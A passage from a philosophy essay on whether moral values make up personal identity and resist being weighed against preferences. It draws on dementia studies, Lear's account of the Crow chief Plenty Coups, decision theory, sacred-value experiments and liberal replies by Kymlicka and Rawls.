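Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. This means the model predicts a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change between two patients who differ by one standard deviation in moral change and are alike in everything else in the model. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15, while memory loss, depression and changes in the other personality traits had no detectable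 effect. Moral change also predicted perceived identity change in separate analyses of patients with frontotemporal dementia (0.80) and Alzheimer's disease (0.56 in the paper's text, 0.52 in its table).

This evidence does not rule out a role for memory. In the Alzheimer's group, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance, so a moderate effect is still possible. The same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a woman who feels she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was. Strohminger and Nichols found that perceived identity change explained the link between moral change and a worse relationship, and that the reverse order fitted less well. But a single survey cannot establish which came first.

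The disease damages a patient's ability to care about other people rather than giving him different values. The study therefore fits Taylor's general claim that an intact person needs some sense of worth better than Sandel's claim that particular attachments make people who they are. But the evidence comes from relatives, who reported how the patients seemed to them. Nobody asked the patients, for the good reason that many people with dementia are unaware of their condition. Still, a man can seem like a stranger to his wife without feeling any different himself.

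### Being the same person in two senses

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that participants in this research were saying how much someone resembled his former self, not whether he was the same individual.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues disagreed in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (2018). People tend to say that Bob is no longer there if he changes from kind to cruel, but that he is the same Bob and has found himself if he changes just as much from cruel to kind. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the similarity between Bob before and after the change could not explain this difference, and that people regard moral goodness as a person's essence.

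In a reply called *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accepted that people believe in a true self that is good, which would make Bob's improvement seem a smaller change than his decline. But they thought almost nobody believes a person ceases to exist when he becomes wicked. If doctors moved Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the patient a new legal identity, but nobody suggests doing this for people who turn bad.

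Everyday practice supports Starmans and Bloom. The best-known real case is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed so much after an iron rod went through his skull that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Joshua Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* points out that no bank would have refused him a withdrawal on the grounds that he was not Phineas. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any contradiction. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes a study by Finlay and Starmans about a man called Tom who receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants thought that Tom's identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not when three-quarters of it did.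 So people seem to have two ideas of being the same person, and Gage could be the same man in one sense and not in the other.

The difference between Bob's decline and his improvement raises another problem for using these studies to support Taylor. *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records that Lee and Feldman (2025) confirmed that people see changes for the better as more reflective of someone's true self, though the effect was about half as large as in the original study. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score high on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral information less weight than others do when judging identity, or no extra weight at all. Both results suggest that participants' answers depend on what they themselves care about, whereas Taylor's claim is about the standards that the person being judged lives by.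 For example, a man who gives up a thirty-year vendetta has lost what organised his life, but participants might well say that he has finally become himself.

### Plenty Coups and the Crow

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear examined what happens when a whole framework collapses. He wrote about Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the western United States who, under pressure, gave up hunting and moved to a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Late in life, Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again. He added, "After this nothing happened."

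Taylor reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and explained what the Crow had lost. Their highest honours went to warriors who counted coups (acts of daring against an enemy). A warrior might plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and then have to hold that line or die. These acts made rival tribes recognise the boundaries of the Crow hunting grounds and were connected with almost everything else in Crow life. Children were named after famous exploits, women danced wearing scalps, and prayers were largely about war.

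On the reservation, a Crow man could not even try to count coups. Lear compares someone who cannot order a buffalo burger because the last buffalo is dead with someone living after restaurants have disappeared, when nothing he did could count as ordering. A Crow who planted his stick on the reservation would have made the same movement as before, but it would no longer have been a brave act. *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* contrasts the Crow's situation with that of Athens after its defeat by Sparta and the American South after the Civil War, where people lost practices they cherished but did not face a complete loss of meaning.

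Taylor quotes a Crow woman who said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Her situation resembles the crisis he had described in *Sources of the Self*, and she does not seem to enjoy being free of inherited standards. Williams's account also fits, because the Crow had lost what gave many of them a reason to want a future.

But Plenty Coups was recognisably the same man, and he continued to make plans and persuade people. As a boy he had gone into the wilderness to seek a vision, as the Crow traditionally did, and had a dream that seemed to foretell the end of their way of life. In the dream, the Chickadee, a bird the Crow valued for its wisdom, survived by watching and learning from others. Plenty Coups took this to mean that the Crow could survive if they did the same. He led them into farming and an alliance with the United States, encouraged the young to attend universities,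 and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large areas of their land. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, which is hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand.

Plenty Coups did this by relying on his people's practice of seeking visions, their respect for the Chickadee, and his wish to save their country, so he did not stand outside all his values. His idea of courage also changed. Lear argues that it became less tied to the battlefield and came to include facing an uncertain future without illusions. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought it was dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say which of them was right, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups had the better grasp of the situation.

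The case is therefore weaker evidence of total collapse than "nothing happened" suggests, because some of the Crow's values survived and gave Plenty Coups something to reason from. Lear's interpretation depends heavily on a few words that the writer Frank Linderman recorded decades after the events. Lear chooses not to read them as expressing depression, but Los Angeles Times' *Discoveries* (2006) quotes the next sentence, "There was little singing anywhere," which sounds at least partly like grief. The two readings are compatible, since people may grieve because what they lived for no longer makes sense. Plenty Coups said that nothing had happened in the years he was describing, even though he had farmed, led his people and fought for their land throughout them.

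## Why highest values resist being weighed against preferences

Plenty Coups gave up some of what the Crow had lived for to save the rest. If those values partly made him who he was, then a person can give up even some constitutive values to save others. The critique's fourth claim, however, is that a person cannot measure his highest goods against his preferences. Decision theory is a good test of this claim, because decision theorists hold that a single scale can represent everything a person cares about if his preferences meet a few conditions.

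### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives each option a number, so that a person prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on preferences. Completeness means that, given any two options, he prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if he likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, he likes C at least as much as A. Someone who preferred B to A, C to B and A to C might pay to trade A for B, B for C and then C for A, and so end up with the option he started with.

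Anyone whose preferences over a finite list meet these two conditions can number the list from worst to best, but the numbers show only the order. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure how much more a person likes one thing than another, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested earlier. Suppose a woman would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

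This method needs two more conditions. Independence means that if she likes one option at least as much as another, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Continuity means that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

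### Putting one value absolutely first

Suppose a man has promised to keep a friend's secret, and consider three outcomes.

- A: he keeps faith and is rich.
- B: he keeps faith and is poor.
- C: he betrays his friend and is rich.

He prefers A to B, because he also values money, and B to C, because he puts faith absolutely first. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that he likes exactly as much as B. But he prefers the gamble to B if it is certain to give him A, and prefers B if the gamble carries any chance of C, even one in a billion. No gamble leaves him indifferent, so continuity fails.

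The failure also appears when we assign numbers to the options. If C is worth 0 and A is worth 1, a gamble with probability *p* of A is worth *p*. B must then be worth less than 1 but more than every *p* below 1, and no real number meets both conditions.

The man can rank all his options consistently. He compares the chance of betrayal first, and looks at his expected wealth only when that chance is the same. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. His preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but representing them takes two numbers for each option, and the theory allows only one.

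But he could not accept any added risk of betrayal, however small, for any other gain. He might drink too much at dinner with friends and let the secret slip, so he would have to stay home if that were even slightly safer. Money, company and his own health would matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which would almost never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about death. Many people say they would not accept even a tiny chance of dying for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

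He could reply that he never promised to minimise the odds. He puts faith first by never knowingly betraying his friend, and dinner is not a betrayal. This is closer to how most people understand a moral prohibition, but he still needs a policy for acts that only might be betrayals, such as repeating a story that may be part of the secret. If he allows himself risks below some limit, he faces a problem that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two acts may each fall below the limit but together exceed it, so his rule would permit either act but not both. This makes his rule hard to state, though it gives him no reason to sell the secret.

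People who say they wouldn't do something "for any amount of money" rarely need to treat avoiding it as absolute. Suppose extra money matters less to the man the more he has, and no fortune could be worth more than 1 unit to him, while betrayal is worth −1,000. No bribe could tempt him. But if being rich is worth 0.9 and being poor 0.1, he would accept a risk of betrayal of up to 8 in 10,000 to go from poor to rich, because the gain of 0.8 divided by 1,000 is 0.0008. His preferences meet all four conditions, so he has a utility function even though he would refuse any bribe.

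Taylor would not be satisfied with this function, because it measures faith and money on the same scale and only gives faith a much larger number, whereas a hypergood is the standard a person uses to judge other goods. Refusing every bribe is consistent with either description, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which is right.

### Raz on what friends will not compare

The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz gave a subtler account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of someone being offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thought this was partly because of what it would mean to treat companionship as something money can match. He considered the two incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He held that believing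 this is "itself a qualification for having certain relations". Refusing to compare them is part of what companionship is, so a person who would name a price for his wife's company does not have that kind of relationship with her.

Raz did not rank companionship above money, because that would mean everyone who gave up companionship for money was acting against reason, and he thought this was false. A woman who spends her life building a company and never has time for anyone may have a good life, though it lacks something that other good lives contain.

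This account avoids the problems of absolute priority. A merchant sailor may leave his wife for six months because the pay is good, and she may have encouraged him to go. He would still be insulted if a stranger offered him the same pay just to stay away from her. The money and the absence are the same in both cases. He objects to selling her company, and he can do so without thinking that six months with her is worth more than any amount of money.

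Ruth Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. In some societies, families negotiate a bride price, and many of those couples presumably love each other. Raz can reply that people in different places rule out different transactions. But then he has described a rule of a social practice, and it is less clear that he has found a fact about how much companionship and money are worth.

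Friends also probably don't need to believe anything about incommensurability. Someone who thought her friendship was worth far more than any sum would turn down an offer for it just as quickly as someone who thought friendship and money could not be compared. Her refusal to treat the friendship as being for sale seems to be what matters. Bernard Williams made a related point in the essay where he discussed ground projects. If a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and stops to check whether morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many". He may have reached the right answer, but his wife could still mind that he had to work it out.

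The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considered a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thought the woman would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and that comparing their total worth would be incoherent. This describes the woman's thinking well, but she still has to choose. If she decides that she owes it to her mother to save her, she has ranked the two courses of action without ranking the two people.

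### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". A simple test isolates one of them. The woman torn between a cellist's post and medical school found neither better for her. If the two were equal, adding $500 to the cellist's salary would make the post better than medical school. If she feels that the money makes no difference to her dilemma, as she may well do even though she would rather have the post with the extra $500 than without it, then the two options were not equal.

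No utility function can represent this. If neither option is better, the function must assign both the same number, and anything with a higher number than one also has a higher number than the other. Her preferences therefore appear to be incomplete.

Chang thinks such options are on a par, which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She argues for it by comparing Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither man seems more creative, and their arts are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step up the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must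 also be comparable with Michelangelo. If neither is better and they are not equal, they must be related in some other way.

The argument resembles the old puzzle in which plucking one hair at a time never makes a man bald, and some philosophers think the two have the same explanation. John Broome, for example, holds that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate whether music or medicine is better for the woman, and there is no need for a fourth relation. Others suggest that one career is better and she just doesn't know which. The small improvement test does not settle which explanation is correct, but each explains why a sensible person might be unable to place all her options on one scale.

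But parity does little to support the claim about highest goods. It can arise between things nobody regards as noble, such as Taylor's holidays in the north and the south, and it means neither option ranks above the other. It also tends to disappear when one option is greatly improved. The woman might take the orchestra post without hesitation at ten times the salary, whereas the stranger would probably make the insult to the sailor worse if he multiplied his offer by ten.

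### What the economist can say

An economist might answer that the critics have misunderstood what utility is. Many economists treat preferences as a summary of what people choose. On this view completeness holds automatically, because the woman has to do something, and whatever she does counts as her preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed only that someone who meets their conditions *can be represented* as maximising expected utility. Their theorem doesn't imply that he consults any numbers or is a detached chooser.

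This is a good reply to anyone who thinks economics depends on such a chooser, but an economist who gives it still has to decide how to describe the options. If the sailor is choosing between "six months away with the money" and "six months at home without it", he is inconsistent, because he accepts the first option from a shipping company and rejects it from the stranger. The economist can remove the inconsistency by describing the stranger's offer as "six months away with the money, having sold his wife's company". Broome defends redescriptions of this kind, arguing that a full description of an option should include any change the context makes to how a person sees it.

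The redescription is reasonable, but someone has to decide which differences count. If every difference counted, any behaviour would be consistent. The economist learns that this difference matters by learning what the sailor would think shabby, so he relies on the sailor's standards of worth before he can write down the utility function. Anyone who infers utilities from behaviour must first decide which differences count.

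A summary of choices also leaves out why people refuse. Two building inspectors turn down a $10,000 bribe. One would have taken $50,000, and the other never considered the money. A bigger offer would distinguish them, but it would not distinguish the second inspector from a third who refuses every bribe because he is terrified of prison. The third is only evaluating weakly, but his choices at each price would be the same as the second's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers therefore think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, which leaves open what people are judging when they refuse.

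### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have tried to answer this question by experiment. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argued that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive as well as hard. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, drew on Raz to explain why. They called a value sacred if a community treats it as so important that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods, and wrote that "to compare is to destroy." They predicted that people would be angry with anyone who made such a comparison, and angrier the longer that person spent on it.

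For their first experiment they recruited 127 students from political groups on campus. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine that American law forbade or restricted, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the others. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either kind. So what counts as sacred differs between groups, as one would expect from Chang's objection to Raz.

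In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version of the story, the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and another boy needed it just as badly. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The researchers combined participants' ratings of his decision into an outrage score.

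| What Robert did | Outrage if he decided slowly (1–7) | Outrage if he decided quickly (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spent the money on other needs | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Taboo: saved Johnny | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Tragic: saved the other boy | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Tragic: saved Johnny | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Participants thought much worse of Robert if he had needed time to decide to save Johnny instead of keeping the money. When he chose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. They evidently objected only to thinking about a child's life in terms of money, not to thinking hard about it.

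An economist could explain part of this without any taboo. If Robert took a long time to choose Johnny, the two options must have seemed nearly equal to him, so he presumably valued the boy's life at not much more than $1,000,000. Participants may have disliked that valuation rather than the act of comparing. But the same reasoning suggests that a Robert who chose the money quickly was more callous than one who agonised first. Participants wanted a more severe punishment for the one who agonised, which fits the idea of a taboo better.

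The participants judged someone else in a fictional story, and they gave up nothing themselves to uphold their principles. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that a community may declare a value infinitely important while its members choose differently in practice.

### Offers that make a deal worse

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nearly half of the settlers (46 per cent) said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Over half of the students (54 per cent) took the same position on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. About four-fifths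 of the refugees took it on the right of return. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. The other participants also opposed compromise, but did not rule it out if the benefit were great enough.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, the basic version proposed two states, with Israel giving up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorbing no refugees. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This would not have changed the practical terms, since Israel would take in no refugees anyway.

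For participants who were not absolutists, the money made the deal more acceptable, as economists would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Absolutists also reacted badly in some experiments that offered a life free from war or violence instead of money. Symbolic concessions reduced the hostility. Compared with the basic deal, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter among absolutist settlers, and the odds of intense anger fell by about half among Palestinian students. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would be carried out, so the concession seems to have mattered for its own sake.

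A utility function that gives money any positive value cannot explain why adding $100 billion would make a deal worse. An economist might say that the offer gave people information. A settler who reads that the United States will pay may conclude that the deal must be bad for Israel, or that the Americans think he is for sale. Raz would predict the second inference, because a settler who draws it takes the offer as an insult.

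All the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured feelings and attitudes rather than behavior. They also could not assign people to be absolutists, so absolutists may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to sacred values, such as how much they trusted foreign governments.

Several of the same researchers later surveyed 1,997 Iranians and found a similar reaction among a small minority who treated nuclear energy as sacred. Both offers of rewards and threats of punishment made them angrier. The pattern did not appear for nuclear weapons. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on people's willingness to fight, also warns that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire, although it adds that conflicts over power and resources may involve a good deal of calculation. These studies come from overlapping teams, so they are weaker confirmation than the same results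 from independent groups.

Two members of the team, Ginges and Atran, also worked on an experiment with real money. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 adults to choose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs. The statements ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Participants could then sell any answer by naming a price between $1 and $100 and signing a document contradicting that answer, or they could refuse to sell. On average they offered 59 per cent of their answers for sale. They priced most answers at $1 or refused to sell them. When 28 of them answered again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer to 96 per cent of the items they had refused to sell. They said they had chosen by right and wrong for 73 per cent of those items, compared with 28 per cent of the items they had been willing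 to sell.

The many $1 prices and refusals suggest that people sort their values into those they will sell and those they won't, and seldom look for an exact price. But refusing cost participants little, because the researchers paid each person the average over all the items. Selling one more answer for $50 would have added only about 80 cents, so some people may have refused because the amount was too small. Brain scans showed more activity for unsold values in areas that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules, which is consistent with the participants' own explanations. This evidence is indirect, though, because the same brain area can be active for many reasons.

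### When people trade after all

People do give up sacred values, and whether they do often depends on how the trade-off is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reviewed research in which people first reacted to a taboo trade-off with outrage, but often accepted it once it was presented as routine or tragic. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about this research, 90 per cent of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption. But Scientific American reports that people become more willing to sell their organs when they hear that doing so is the only way to prevent deaths.

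Political leaders can be similarly flexible. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". Hamad was prepared to discuss something that many of the refugees in the survey had said they would never trade, though he was presumably not putting a finite value on it by asking for an apology. Drawing on random surveys and interviews with leaders, Atran and Axelrod argued in *Reframing Sacred Values* that reframing a dispute can help overcome obstacles to settling it.

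Sceptics conclude that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people who call them absolute will compromise once the stakes are high enough. On this view, the new description gives them an excuse for a bargain they already wanted. This must sometimes be true, but it doesn't fit the peace deals very well, because the absolutists rejected large benefits and responded to concessions that brought them nothing practical. The people in the organ example also have a real reason to change their minds, since a seller whose kidney is the only way to save someone is weighing his body against a life rather than against money.

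These cases are a problem for the claim that highest goods cannot be weighed at all. The tragic version of Johnny's story has no solution unless someone compares two children's claims, and participants respected Robert for taking trouble over the decision. People do resist weighing a sacred value against an ordinary want, especially when the comparison would betray a relationship they are part of. A father who works for a health service may have to decide which treatments for children are worth their cost. His patients need him to do this well, because $1,000,000 spent on one transplant might save twenty children if spent on something else. But if he made the same calculation about his own daughter's treatment, she could reasonably feel that he had stopped thinking as her father.

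Robert's $1,000,000 could also have saved lives, since the hospital would have spent it on equipment and doctors. If he had explained that the equipment would save ten other children, participants might have seen the choice as tragic and thought better of him for hesitating. They would then have wanted to know whether the ten children existed, because a manager who wanted a larger salary budget could have made the same claim.

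## The liberal reply that any value can be revised

People who refuse to trade their highest values for money may still come to doubt them. Kymlicka argued that liberalism needs only people who are free to question any end they have, not a self without ends.

### Comparing one life with another

Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, gave a more modest reading of the claim Sandel had attacked, that the self is prior to its ends. He took it to mean only that any end can be re-examined. To re-examine an end, a person must be able to imagine herself without it, but she does not have to imagine herself without any ends, because she compares her present life with another that has its own ends. Kymlicka developed the argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989).

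Suppose a woman who has run her family's dairy farm for twenty years wonders whether to sell it. She imagines herself as a teacher in the nearest town, still worrying about her brother and still going to the same church. She can ask which life would be better. If she tried to compare her life as a farmer with the life of someone who cared about nothing, she would have no basis for judging between them.

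Kymlicka thought people need this freedom because they can be wrong about what is worth doing. *Liberal Defense of Rawls and Kymlicka Against the Communitarian Critique* traces his liberal principles to "our essential interest in living a good life", meaning a life that really is good, and a person may discover that hers is not. If choosing farming were enough to make it worthwhile, the farmer could not be mistaken about it and would have no reason to reconsider. Kymlicka's case for freedom therefore fits Taylor's view that choice does not create the highest values.

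He also criticised liberals who value choice for its own sake. If they were right, people would benefit from deciding afresh each morning who to be, and someone who had chosen a spouse twenty times would be better off than someone content with their first choice. Commitments, he wrote, "aren't the sort of thing that we question every day". When he writes a book, he wants to say something worth saying, and he values freedom because it lets him do that.

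A person can question an end without being able to drop it. The mother in Frankfurt's example could question whether to keep her child, but she could not give the child up. Kymlicka can accept this, because he defends her freedom to ask the question and to act on the answer if she can. The claim that people can question any value is safer than the claim that they can give up any value.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

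The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, and can never put it in dry dock to start again from the keel. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship supports them. Using old beams and driftwood, they could eventually make the whole ship new.

Neurath compared science to a ship that must be rebuilt at sea, and the comparison also suits Kymlicka's view of values. The detached chooser would need a dry dock, a place to stand while he took all his values apart. Kymlicka's farmer only needs to rely on some of her values while she revises another. A person may be able to question each of her values at some time without being able to question all of them at once, so a liberal can accept that wholesale detachment is impossible and still defend piecemeal revision.

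A hypergood is more like the keel than a plank, because a person uses it to judge their other values. Kymlicka's claim has to cover hypergoods too, but they need a separate account of how people revise them. There may also be one value that nobody can examine without relying on it. If the farmer asked whether it matters that her life is really good, she would take the question seriously only if she already cared about the answer. Kymlicka could say that this interest is the point of examining one's ends, not one of those ends, but he would still be admitting that people do not choose it.

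People who could draw only on the values they already held could rearrange them but could hardly improve them. People often get new values from neighbours, books and strangers, which gives Kymlicka a reason to protect free speech and free association. Someone who has met only one way of life may be free to question it but have little to compare it with.

### Working on an identity that others supplied

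The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes the materials in more detail in *The Ethics of Individuality*, the first chapter of his book *The Ethics of Identity* (2005). He holds that people make their lives, but from the "materials that history has given" them. He rejects two other pictures of how people become who they are. In one, which he traces to romanticism, the self already exists in full and a person only has to find it. In the other, which he calls existentialist, nothing is there until the person makes it.

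Appiah's main example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens has tried all his life to be the best butler he can. At the end of the book he resolves to improve his "bantering", because his new American employer seems to expect it. Appiah argues that bantering really has value for Stevens, given the life he has made, though it may have none for anybody else. But Stevens did not invent that life. He needed great houses, an employer, and the example of his father, also a butler. Somebody born fifty years later could not be a butler in the same way, however much he wanted to.

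Appiah imagines a machine that gives its users any talents and desires they like, from Mozart's musicality to a taste for rap, while other machines do all the necessary work. He uses it to show what would be missing if people could choose everything about themselves. He thinks this world would be "a kind of hell", because nobody would have a reason to choose one set of qualities over another and nobody would achieve anything by choosing. He may exaggerate the first problem, since a new user would still have her old tastes to choose by. The second seems more serious, because she could have Mozart's gift without having practised.

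Stevens is a harder case for liberals than Appiah suggests. His employer, Lord Darlington, becomes a tool of the Nazi government. Appiah thinks that Stevens's life seems a failure because Darlington's was one, and that Stevens could have been proud of his service if he had served Churchill. But in the novel Darlington also orders him to dismiss two maids because they are Jewish, and Stevens obeys against his own instincts, even though the housekeeper tells him it is wrong. He had what he needed to question his loyalty, including her objection and his own idea of dignity. But the freedom to re-examine his ends did little for him, because he took pride in not using it.

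### Where a liberal self gets its direction

MacIntyre and Taylor might say that Stevens at least had a purpose. They worry that people in liberal societies lack one, a condition that MacIntyre describes with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's term *anomie*. Andrew Jason Cohen (2004), in *Defending Liberalism Against the Anomie Challenge*, sets out their reasoning. A liberal state refuses to endorse any way of life as best, so people must work out alone what is worth doing. Without others to confirm their beliefs, they come to doubt those beliefs and eventually their own worth. MacIntyre held that a person needs a friend who is also a teacher in order to learn what is good for him, and he complained that modern people treat their separation from such ties as an achievement.

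Cohen argues that the right to choose one's way of life is itself a good, which a liberal society can openly support. He prefers this answer to another that liberals could give, that the state may promote several goods instead of one. In practice, supporting the right to choose means toleration, which Cohen defines as deliberately and on principle leaving alone people one opposes, while believing one could interfere. A tolerant society can still have many institutions that tell people how to live, provided people join them voluntarily.

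Cohen is right that priests, grandmothers and trade unions can speak about the good life even when the government stays silent. A widower who no longer knows what to do with his days, for example, can find friends and teachers in a choir. The critics might answer that a man who leaves every congregation as soon as it criticises him gets no real confirmation of his beliefs. Although this is a good reason for him to stay and listen, it does little to justify the state choosing his congregation.

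Cohen also says that if people today do suffer from anomie, liberalism is not to blame. Philosophical argument alone cannot settle this. It can show that liberal principles allow strong associations, but only evidence about actual societies could show whether those associations survive when everyone is free to leave them.

### Citizens and persons

Rawls answered Sandel by limiting the scope of his theory. In his 1985 article *Justice As Fairness*, he proposed to apply toleration to philosophy itself. Citizens disagree about the nature of the self much as they disagree about religion, so a public account of justice should avoid taking sides on either. His description of citizens as free and independent applies to them only in politics. He expanded the idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005), a book about how people divided by incompatible but reasonable doctrines can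 live together in a stable and just society.

Citizens are free in this political sense partly because their legal standing does not depend on their conception of the good. A woman who leaves her church keeps her vote, her house and her other basic rights. Rawls illustrated this with Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, an example the critics also used. The convert may truly say that he is no longer the same person, because his "nonpublic identity" has changed, but his public identity has not.

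Rawls also called citizens "self-originating sources of valid claims", which sounds a lot like the chooser of ends he was rejecting. He explained that he was contrasting citizens with slaves, whom a slave society does not recognize as making claims of their own. A believer who asks for Saturdays off may think the demand comes from God. Rawls's state does not contradict her, but it treats the request as hers, whatever its source.

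Rawls allowed that in private life people may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties. He added that without them people would be disoriented and might see no point in carrying on. Taylor and Williams had said almost the same. Rawls thought that reasoning behind the veil of ignorance in the original position no more commits people to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits them to thinking they are landlords.

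Rawls admitted that disclaiming a theory of the self did not prove he had avoided one. He allowed that any talk of responsible persons may assume something about what persons are, but he thought such an assumption would be too general to favour one philosophical account over another. That seems right for the passages he was defending, since a person can agree to ignore her religion in one argument whatever she believes about the self. But relying only on so general an assumption also means that Rawls could no longer use the self's priority to its ends to explain why rights should come first.

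### Whether people can keep the two apart

Sandel thought this was the new position's weak point. *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy* quotes his judgment that Rawls had rescued the priority of right from disputes about the self "only at the cost of rendering it vulnerable on other grounds". Sandel asked why people who may be bound by loyalties they cannot stand apart from should set those loyalties aside when they vote.

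Sandel used the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Senator Stephen Douglas as an example. Douglas wanted settlers in each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery, and wanted national politics to leave the moral question alone. Lincoln replied that this would make sense only if slavery were not a serious wrong. Sandel concluded that people cannot decide whether to set a moral question aside without first taking some view of the answer. He likewise argued that leaving the decision about abortion to each woman seems reasonable only if the Catholic Church is mistaken about the moral status of the foetus.

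Rawls could condemn slavery without appealing to anyone's religion. In the 1985 article he listed its rejection among the settled convictions that any acceptable account of justice must fit. But Americans had not settled the question in 1858. Even so, Lincoln did not have to rely on scripture either, and he often appealed to the Declaration of Independence, which belonged to the political tradition he shared with Douglas. Sandel's example shows that political principles have moral content, as Rawls agreed, but not that citizens have to settle all their religious disagreements before they can agree on any principle.

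Keeping the two identities apart also need not divide a person. The American political theorist Amy Gutmann argued in *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism* (1985; reprinted in Matravers and Pike, *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, 2003) that if people's values make them who they are, then her commitment to other people's religious freedom is as much a part of her as being Jewish and celebrating Passover with her family. A devout man may likewise find it unthinkable to leave his church and still want the law to protect his neighbour who leaves, perhaps because he believes that God does not value forced worship.

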